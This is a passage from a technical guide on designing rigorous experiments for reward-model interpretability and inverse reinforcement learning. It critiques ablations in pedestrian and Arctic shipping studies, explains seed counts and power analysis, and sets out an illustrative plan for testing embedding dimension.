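A sparse dictionary allows fewer rotations but doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose an activation is (1, 1) and the reward is its first number minus its second, which is zero. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives contributions of 1 and −1, so removing either feature changes the reward. A dictionary that includes the direction (1, 1)/√2 can describe the same activation with one feature, whose contribution is zero. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation perfectly, but we might infer from the first that two opposing considerations cancel and from the second that nothing relevant is present.

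The size of the dictionary can change which feature looks most important. Suppose a small dictionary has one feature for politeness, and removing it lowers the reward by 0.10 on average. A larger dictionary might have separate features for thanks and apologies, and removing them might lower the reward by an average of 0.06 and 0.04 respectively. A feature for correct arithmetic with an average effect of 0.08 would rank second in the small dictionary and first in the large one, although the reward model is the same.

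The random seed can also affect which features a sparse autoencoder finds. Training starts from random directions and has many solutions of similar quality, so two runs can divide the same activations into different features. Feature numbers are arbitrary, so even a feature that both runs find can have a different number in each.

Hoang and colleagues varied the type of dictionary while keeping the model, layer and size fixed. In a task that required completing rules about invented words, their selection procedure found 78 features in the ReLU dictionary, 22 in the TopK dictionary and 20 in the Matryoshka dictionary. Removing these features left accuracies of 71.3%, 47.1% and 17.9% respectively, so removing the largest set had the smallest effect. The type of dictionary therefore greatly changes how concentrated the relevant information appears to be. The experiment did not vary the seed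 or the size, which could also affect the results.

The choice of probe can cause similar instability even when the dictionary stays fixed. Tiwari and colleagues fitted another kind of truth probe with different penalties on its weights. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but its 30 most important features changed. A weak penalty kept about 23 of the 30 found without a penalty, a stronger one kept about 18, and the strongest kept only about 4. The researchers left this probe out of their main experiments because its most important features depended so heavily on the penalty.

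Comparing feature numbers or labels across dictionaries is therefore not very useful. A researcher can instead remove the features related to one concept in each dictionary and check whether the rewards for the same responses change by similar amounts. If the changes are similar, the finding probably doesn't depend on how a particular dictionary divided the activations. Otherwise, the researcher can report the result for each dictionary but can't conclude that the reward model has a single feature for the concept.

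## Designing the experiment: controls, interactions and repeats

The two models compared in an ablation may differ in more than the part under test. Removing an input can change the size of the network, and refitting uses a new random seed and perhaps a different sample of data. Two IRL studies, one of pedestrians and one of ships, show how much the design of the comparison limits what a researcher can conclude.

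### Removing height from a pedestrian model

Gupta and Gunukula (2024), in *Evaluating MEDIRL*, tried to reproduce a 2018 study in which Fahad, Chen and Guo used deep maximum-entropy IRL to predict how people walk through crowds. They had no code to start from, so they wrote their own, and they used only 100 lines of data for training and 40 for testing so that it would run on a laptop. They trained for three epochs according to the main text, but 50 according to the appendix. They also left out the original feature map, which represented the social side of navigation.

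They then changed one part of the model at a time, retrained it, and measured the average distance between the predicted and real positions.

| Change to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 1.12 m |
| Remove height from the state | 0.91 m |
| Remove the discount factor | 1.13 m |
| Remove the second hidden layer | 1.14 m |
| Use a different activation function | 1.15 m |
| Replace the maximum-entropy loss with mean squared error | 1.15 m |

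Gupta and Gunukula had hypothesised that removing height would help. They reason that the pedestrians did not move vertically, so height only added error. This is plausible with only 100 lines of training data.

How they measured error could also explain the result. They do not state whether the error covers two dimensions or three. If they scored the original model in three dimensions and the reduced model in two, only the original model's score would include vertical error. A typical vertical error of 0.65 metres would account for the whole difference, since √(0.91² + 0.65²) is about 1.12. Scoring both models on horizontal position alone would remove this doubt.

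They report one error for each model and no variation between repeated fits, so differences of 0.01 to 0.03 metres are impossible to interpret. They still describe the 0.03-metre increase from mean squared error as significant. The 0.21-metre improvement is seven times as large, so less likely to be noise, but only repeated fits could show how much less likely.

Two of the other ablations have further problems. If the network has a single output, removing the second hidden layer cuts it from about 8.4 million parameters to about 20,000. The error rose by only 0.02 metres, which suggests that the test was too small to reveal any benefit from the larger network. The paper describes the discount factor ablation in one place as making the model consider only immediate consequences, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0, and in another as making the distance of a reward irrelevant, which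 corresponds to 1. The original value was 0.01, so changing it to 0 would have almost no effect, while changing it to 1 would have a large one.

The study supports only the conclusion that one model without height had a lower reported error on 40 lines of data. It does not show that the original reward relied on height, because nobody masked height in the fitted model. It also does not show that removing height would help a model that included the missing social features. The 2018 study reported an error of 0.40 metres with those features and far more data.

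### A matched control for latent context

In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) used much more data and a better control. They studied 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic over nine shipping seasons. They divided the sea into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 7 kilometres wide, and the model had to predict which neighbouring cell a ship would enter next. Each state had 20 features, of which five described ice and weather, six described the ship's location and goal, and nine were fixed attributes of the ship.

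Ships may differ in ways these features do not record, such as their captains' tolerance for risk. Some IRL methods account for this with a latent context, a short vector the model infers from a few of a demonstrator's trajectories and uses as an extra input to the reward and policy. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues asked whether such a vector captures hidden preferences or only repeats information already in the state.

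They compared three models:

- a linear reward, fitted by maximum causal entropy IRL;
- a nonlinear reward, fitted by a form of adversarial IRL;
- PEMIRL, which adds an eight-number context to the nonlinear reward and infers it from three voyages by each ship.

They trained each with three seeds and tested it on 41 ships that were not in the training data. The table converts the average log-likelihood, weighting each ship equally, into a typical probability for the ship's real next move.

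| Model | Typical probability of the real move |
|---|---|
| Linear reward | 15.7% |
| Nonlinear reward | 23.7% |
| Nonlinear reward with context | 19.8% |

The nonlinear reward without context raised the probability by 51% over the linear reward, and adding context then reduced it by 16.5%. The latent-context model would therefore still beat the simple linear one by about 26% (1.51 × 0.835 = 1.26). Researchers often compare these two models, but here that comparison would credit context with a gain that came from the nonlinear reward.

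The model without context is a control roughly matched to PEMIRL in capacity. It has the same nonlinear architecture, optimiser and training budget, and lacks only the context and the parts that infer it. PEMIRL has more capacity because its reward network has eight extra inputs and a separate network infers the context, so a shortage of capacity cannot explain PEMIRL's lower score.

PEMIRL also has a training objective that stops the model from ignoring the context. This objective was unstable, so the researchers had to limit its rewards and gradients to train the model. The 16.5% loss therefore reflects both the effect of having a context and the difficulty of learning one.

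The 51% gain from the linear to the nonlinear reward does not isolate the effect of nonlinearity, because the two rewards also use different fitting algorithms and only the nonlinear one receives the ship's action as an input.

### What the context contained

A model can perform badly with a context because it does not use that context. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues checked one of the three trained models for this. The context varied between ships, and changing only the context moved the reward 60% as much as changing the state and action. A linear probe predicted the nine ship attributes from the context with an R² of 0.63, where 1 is perfect. The model was using its context, but much of that context repeated information already in the state.

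They then removed the nine ship attributes from the state and retrained all three models. Before running this test, they hypothesized that context might make up for the missing information. They call the test preregistered, although they name no public registry. The table gives the average log-likelihood per move, where higher is better.

| Model | All 20 features | Without the 9 ship attributes |
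|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | −1.85 | −2.08 |
| Nonlinear reward | −1.44 | −1.38 |
| Nonlinear reward with context | −1.62 | −1.57 |

Context's disadvantage stayed at 0.18 with the attributes hidden, but it should have shrunk if context could replace them. The nonlinear reward did slightly better without the attributes, but by no more than the variation between seeds, so there is no sign it needed them. Hiding the attributes lowered the probe's R² to 0.14. If the researchers fitted and scored the probe on the same 41 ships, eight random numbers per ship would give an R² of about 0.2 on average, so 0.14 is no evidence that the context identified the ships.

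The linear reward got clearly worse, and this may be because the attributes had helped it. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues argue that the attributes cannot explain the change, because a ship's attributes stay constant during a voyage and a constant added to every step's reward cancels out. But the constant cancels only if every route takes the same number of steps. In their model, the rewards stop when the ship reaches its goal, so a constant can favour shorter or longer routes.

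The researchers also examined why the ships differed. Ships differed mainly in speed, but the model predicts only direction, so a preference for speed could hardly improve its predictions. Routes explained more of the variation in behaviour than ships did, and subtracting each route's average removed most of the variation between ships. This supports the researchers' view that the ships behaved differently because they sailed different routes. But if one ship makes most of the voyages on a route, subtracting the route's average also removes the effect of that ship's habits.

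### Why the measures disagreed

The three models ranked differently on two further tests. The first used the reward to plan a whole route and measured its Hausdorff distance from the real route, which is the furthest that either route strays from the other. The second, a relearning test, measured how often a new policy reached the goal. A random policy reached it 8.9% of the time.

| Model | Distance from the real route | New policy reaches the goal |
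|---|---|---|
| Linear reward | 46 km | 17.5% |
| Nonlinear reward | 947 km | 59.1% |
| Nonlinear reward with context | 1,030 km | 59.2% |

Likelihood measures how well a reward predicts one move at a time, always from a cell that the real ship visited. In a planned route, each move starts where the last one ended, so an early mistake can take the ship into waters where the reward is unreliable. A planner can also favour a route because small errors in the reward add up along it over hundreds of steps. These problems may explain why the nonlinear rewards produced routes 12 to 14 times too long, despite predicting single moves better.

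The linear reward led ships along roughly the right corridor but often not all the way to the goal. Its routes averaged 77% of the correct length. Stopping short increases the Hausdorff distance only moderately but counts as a complete failure in the relearning test. In that test, the share of voyages that reached the goal peaked at 38.5%, then fell to 17.5% as the new policies learned to loiter in high-reward cells.

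The new policies trained on the nonlinear rewards often reached the goal, but by indirect routes. They learned by trial and error for a limited time, while the route planner computed its plan directly from the reward, so the two methods could easily produce different behaviour from the same reward.

The state-only reward from the full form of adversarial IRL did best in the relearning test, at 81%. So the choice of reward formula mattered far more in that test than the context did.

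### Hidden preferences the model missed

A null result for context is convincing only if the method can find hidden preferences when they exist. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues tested this with artificial ships. In one test, half the ships received a bonus for sailing north and the other half for sailing south. Even a policy that knew each ship's group gained only 0.031 in log-likelihood, so a context could add little.

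In another test, each ship had one of two habits of moving in certain compass directions, and knowing a ship's habit improved the score by 0.133. PEMIRL still scored lower than the model without context (−1.60 against −1.48), and a probe of PEMIRL's context distinguished the two habits no better than chance.

These tests used one seed and ten test ships, but they weaken the main conclusion considerably. They suggest that this version of PEMIRL misses hidden differences even when detecting them would help. This context model's failure to help with the real ships therefore does not show that those ships had no hidden preferences.

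The researchers used an eight-dimensional context in all their own models. They also ran the original PEMIRL code, which uses three dimensions and achieved a better log-likelihood of −1.29. But the difference in scores isn't reliable evidence about the effect of dimension, because that version also cut or padded every voyage to 100 steps and trained its policy partly by direct imitation, and its contexts became nearly identical.

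### Choosing the hypothesis and the control

The shipping results give a practical reason to choose the main measure in advance. The linear reward did better on routes and the nonlinear reward did better on likelihood, so a researcher could report only the measure that favored the reward they preferred. Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, the main measure and the analysis before seeing the results. A dated public record is the strongest form because readers can check it.

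*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends testing a clear, falsifiable hypothesis about how an algorithm behaves rather than trying to show that the algorithm is good. "A larger embedding helps" is too vague to falsify. A better hypothesis is that increasing the embedding from 16 to 128 dimensions changes the inferred reward more than changing the random seed does.

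The control needs as much tuning as the model under test. Patterson and colleagues repeated a well-known comparison of two robot-control algorithms, using 30 runs for each instead of the original 5. The newer algorithm, SAC, had seemed much better than the older one, DDPG, but DDPG was competitive under the same conditions when they tuned it properly. Similarly, an IRL researcher who tunes the learning rate for a large embedding and reuses it for a small one could create a false effect of dimension.

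### Factors that interact

Changing one factor at a time measures its effect only at the current settings of the other factors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from policy training on the HalfCheetah robot. When the policy network's two layers were enlarged from 64 units each to 400 and 300, the average return fell from 2,201 to −1,180 with the PPO algorithm but rose from 4,198 to 5,579 with DDPG. Whether the larger network helped or hurt therefore depended on the algorithm.

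The 2021 sweep of adversarial imitation found similar interactions between regularisers and input normalisation. To detect an interaction, a researcher has to cross the factors, that is, test the combinations of their settings.

Each added yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations, so four choices give 16. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a balanced selection of 8 that separates the effect of each single choice from the interactions between pairs. However, this selection mixes some pairwise interactions with one another, so it suits a first screening of many choices but not a study whose main question is whether two particular choices interact.

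Detecting an interaction also takes more data than detecting a simple difference of the same size. The estimate of an interaction combines four averages instead of two, so if every combination is equally noisy, detecting it as reliably takes twice as many runs per combination.

### How many seeds?

Henderson and colleagues trained the same algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked like results from different algorithms, and a statistical test gave p = 0.0016. A researcher who had labelled the groups "with feature" and "without feature" would have reported an effect that did not exist.

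The number of seeds needed depends on the variation between them, σ, and the smallest difference worth detecting, Δ. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual approximation is

seeds per model ≈ 16 × (σ / Δ)²

*What Broke & Why* (2026) applies this kind of power analysis to language-model training, where the standard deviation of scores between seeds was about 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds for each model, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) also recommends choosing the number of seeds by power analysis instead of by habit.

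Three seeds are rarely enough. A 95% confidence interval for an average extends t × σ/√n on each side, and Patterson and colleagues give t as 4.303 for three runs and 2.262 for ten. That is 2.5 standard deviations on each side with three runs and 0.7 with ten. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues found that intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and they chose ten.

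Even ten runs can mislead if a method occasionally fails. Patterson and colleagues studied an algorithm that failed badly in about 5% of runs on one task. A set of ten runs will include no such failure about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), which makes the algorithm look better and more consistent than it is. About 30 runs were enough for an accurate average in this case.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend reporting intervals instead of single averages. They compute the intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the runs and recalculates the result. In their tests, these intervals were too narrow with three runs but reliable from about ten. Those tests pooled 26 games, so ten runs per game gave 260 scores. Ten runs on a single task give much less protection against intervals that are too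 narrow.

Agarwal and colleagues also favour the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores before averaging. It works well for summarising many tasks of different difficulty, but the dropped runs may be the most important ones for judging whether an inferred reward is stable. If one embedding leads to an absurd reward in 1 fit out of 20, the report should include that fit.

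Seeds are only one source of noise. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) found that random starting weights caused much less variation than the division of data into training and test sets. In IRL, it makes sense to divide the data by demonstrator, as the shipping study did, so that the test covers new people or ships. But that study used only one division, so its variation between seeds does not show how much the results depend on which 41 ships were in the test set.

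Pairing runs reduces noise without adding more of them. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) starts every model from the same random state in each of 50 runs, then averages the 50 differences between models. If a data split is hard for both models, that difficulty cancels out in the difference. When paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, pairing gives the same precision with half as many seeds.

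### Known rewards and null results

A synthetic task with a known reward, like the one recommended earlier for checking ablations, should accompany any test on real behaviour. The task should contain the effect under study, such as a feature that only a larger embedding can retain. If the experiment can't detect a difference that the researcher built into the synthetic task, finding no difference in real data is only weak evidence that none exists.

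A null result needs a confidence interval as much as a positive one does. In the shipping study, policies reached the goal 59.2% of the time when trained on the reward with context and 59.1% when trained on the reward without it. With three seeds and a standard deviation of 5.2 points for the context model, a rough 95% interval for the difference extends about 12 points each way. Context could therefore have raised or lowered the success rate by several points without the experiment detecting it.

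If researchers publish only the ablations that change something, readers will overestimate how often design choices matter. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) notes that even a well-controlled ablation measures a component's contribution on one benchmark, and does not show that the component would help on another.

### An illustrative plan

The following plan tests whether embedding dimension changes an inferred reward. It is an illustration, and its results are invented.

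The researcher compares four embedding dimensions (16, 32, 64 and 128) and two reward heads, the networks that turn the embedding into a reward. One head is linear and the other has a single hidden layer. The researcher runs every combination with the same ten seeds, which gives 4 × 2 × 10 = 80 runs. Each seed fixes the demonstration split, the encoder's training and the head's starting weights.

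Retraining without each of five input features in turn adds 5 × 80 = 400 runs, for a total of 480. The researcher removes the feature from the raw state and retrains the encoder as well as the head, because the embedding could otherwise still carry the missing information. One of the five should be a dummy feature of random numbers, to show how large an "effect" appears when nothing important is removed.

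**Keeping the head the same size** takes some arithmetic. With k inputs and h hidden units, the head has hk input weights, h output weights and h + 1 constants, so

parameters = h(k + 2) + 1

If h stayed at 32, the head would have 577 parameters at 16 dimensions and 4,161 at 128. A change in the reward could then come from the larger head. Reducing h as k grows keeps the total almost constant:

| Embedding dimension | Hidden units | Parameters in the head |
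|---|---|---|
| 16 | 231 | 4,159 |
| 32 | 122 | 4,149 |
| 64 | 63 | 4,159 |
| 128 | 32 | 4,161 |

This makes the heads differ in width. Ten extra runs at 16 dimensions with 32 hidden units would test whether width matters. If they give much the same rewards as the runs with 231 units, width is unlikely to explain a difference between dimensions.

The same method does not work for the linear head, whose k + 1 parameters increase from 17 to 129, so its results cannot separate the effect of dimension from that of capacity. The researcher should also tune the weight penalty separately for each combination, with the same number of attempts, because the strength of a given penalty can change with dimension.

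**The noise level** is the distance between rewards that differ only in their seed. The researcher measures all distances with the same method, sample of transitions and discount factor. Ten runs at one dimension form 45 pairs. Comparing ten runs at one dimension with ten at another gives 90 pairs with different seeds. The researcher leaves out the ten pairs with the same seed because they share their data and would look too similar.

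Suppose runs at 16 dimensions are on average 0.10 apart and runs at 128 are 0.12 apart, so the noise level is the average of the two, 0.11. If runs at 16 dimensions are on average 0.12 from runs at 128, changing the dimension matters hardly more than changing the seed. If that distance is 0.30, it exceeds the noise level by 0.19, which suggests a real effect.

The pairs share runs, so they are not 90 independent measurements, and a relabelling test allows for this. The researcher swaps the labels "16" and "128" for some of the seeds, recalculates the excess, and repeats this for every combination of seeds. Ten seeds give 1,024 combinations, but swapping the labels for one set of seeds gives the same excess as swapping them for all the others, which leaves 512 distinct results. If dimension makes no difference, the result from the real labels is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 512.

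Three seeds would give only 4 distinct results, so the real labelling could never rank better than the top 25%. The plan also makes 12 comparisons, one for each of six pairs of dimensions in each of two heads. A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by 12, which gives 0.42%. Ten seeds can meet that threshold because they can reach 0.2%, but eight can reach only 0.8%.

Before the first run, the researcher would write down what counts as an effect of dimension:

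- The excess distance is at least 0.05, or some other size that would matter in practice.
- It passes the corrected relabelling test.
- It appears with the hidden-layer head at a constant parameter count, and the extra runs rule out width as the cause.

An excess that appears only with the linear head could be an effect of capacity. If the distance between rewards learned with different seeds grows from 0.10 to 0.25 as the embedding dimension rises, the larger embedding has made the reward less stable. This is worth reporting even if the rewards are the same on average.

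Running the same grid on a synthetic task shows which rewards are more accurate and whether the two factors interact. Suppose that going from 16 to 128 dimensions reduces the distance from the true reward by 0.25 with the linear head (from 0.40 to 0.15), but by only 0.02 with the hidden layer (from 0.16 to 0.14). Someone who tested only the linear head would recommend the larger embedding in every case, even though it barely helps with the hidden layer.

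The 80 runs cover only reward fitting. A relearning test with three new policies for each reward adds 240 policy-training runs. Three policies trained on the same reward are not independent tests of the embedding, so the researcher should average their results before comparing dimensions.

If all this requires too much computing, testing fewer combinations is better than using fewer seeds. Running the feature removals only at 16 and 128 dimensions, with the hidden-layer head, reduces them from 400 runs to 100. Patterson and colleagues advise choosing an environment small enough for a complete experiment when computing power is limited. A grid world with a known reward would be a reasonable place to start.
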